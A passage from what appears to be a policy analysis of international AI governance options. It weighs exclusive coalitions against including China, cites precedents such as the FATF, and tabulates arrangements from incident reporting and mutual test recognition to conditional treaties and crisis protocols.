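China has objected to exclusive groups since 2023, and other governments already worry about having to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. A coalition that gives American models only to countries that follow its rules would probably add to the pressure to choose, and China could offer its own models on easier terms. Chatham House warns that even attempts to connect countries' rules could, if handled badly, fragment those rules further.

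Small groups can still build tools that a wider agreement would need, such as a definition of an incident, a test that two laboratories can repeat and a trained emergency team. Without these, an agency that included both leading powers would have to start from nothing. Small groups can also grow, as the FATF did when China joined in 2007, 18 years after the G7 founded it.

How far the objection applies depends on what a group withholds. If the group publishes a reporting form or a testing method, China could copy it without joining. Restricting chips or models pressures outsiders, but it also gives them a reason to build an alternative. The Montreal Protocol and the FATF used such pressure successfully, but on issues where no major power was trying to win a race by staying out. Governments that want China to join later should therefore start with reporting, testing and emergency plans, publish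 what they can, and state in advance what new members must do.

| Arrangement | Must both the United States and China join? | Verification needed | Effect on outsiders | What exists already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | No, but reports from their developers matter most | Little, since victims can report too | They gain warnings | OECD criteria; duties in the EU and California; a planned American-Chinese channel |
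| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Yes, if it is to cover developers | Little for a ban on use; model tests for developers' duties | They gain protection | Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, but no global duty on AI developers |
| Accepting one another's tests | No | Checks on laboratories | Small countries gain results; foreign developers may have to test again | Joint guidance for simple tests |
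| Regional binding law | No | Regulators check companies | Foreign developers must comply in order to sell | EU AI Act; Council of Europe convention, not in force by late October 2026 |
| US-led coalition | Only the United States | Members could review one another's regulators | They may lose access to models | OpenAI's proposals and the testing network |
| Middle-power models | Neither | Members check shared sites and security | They gain a supplier, and the race gains a developer | Shared computing programmes, but no joint frontier model |
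| Conditional treaty | Depends on the threshold | As much as any treaty with the same limits | None until it takes effect | Precedents in other fields, but no frontier AI treaty |
| Crisis protocols | No, though both would help | Little beforehand; access to records afterwards | They gain help if members share it | Proposals, and institutes that could host the teams |
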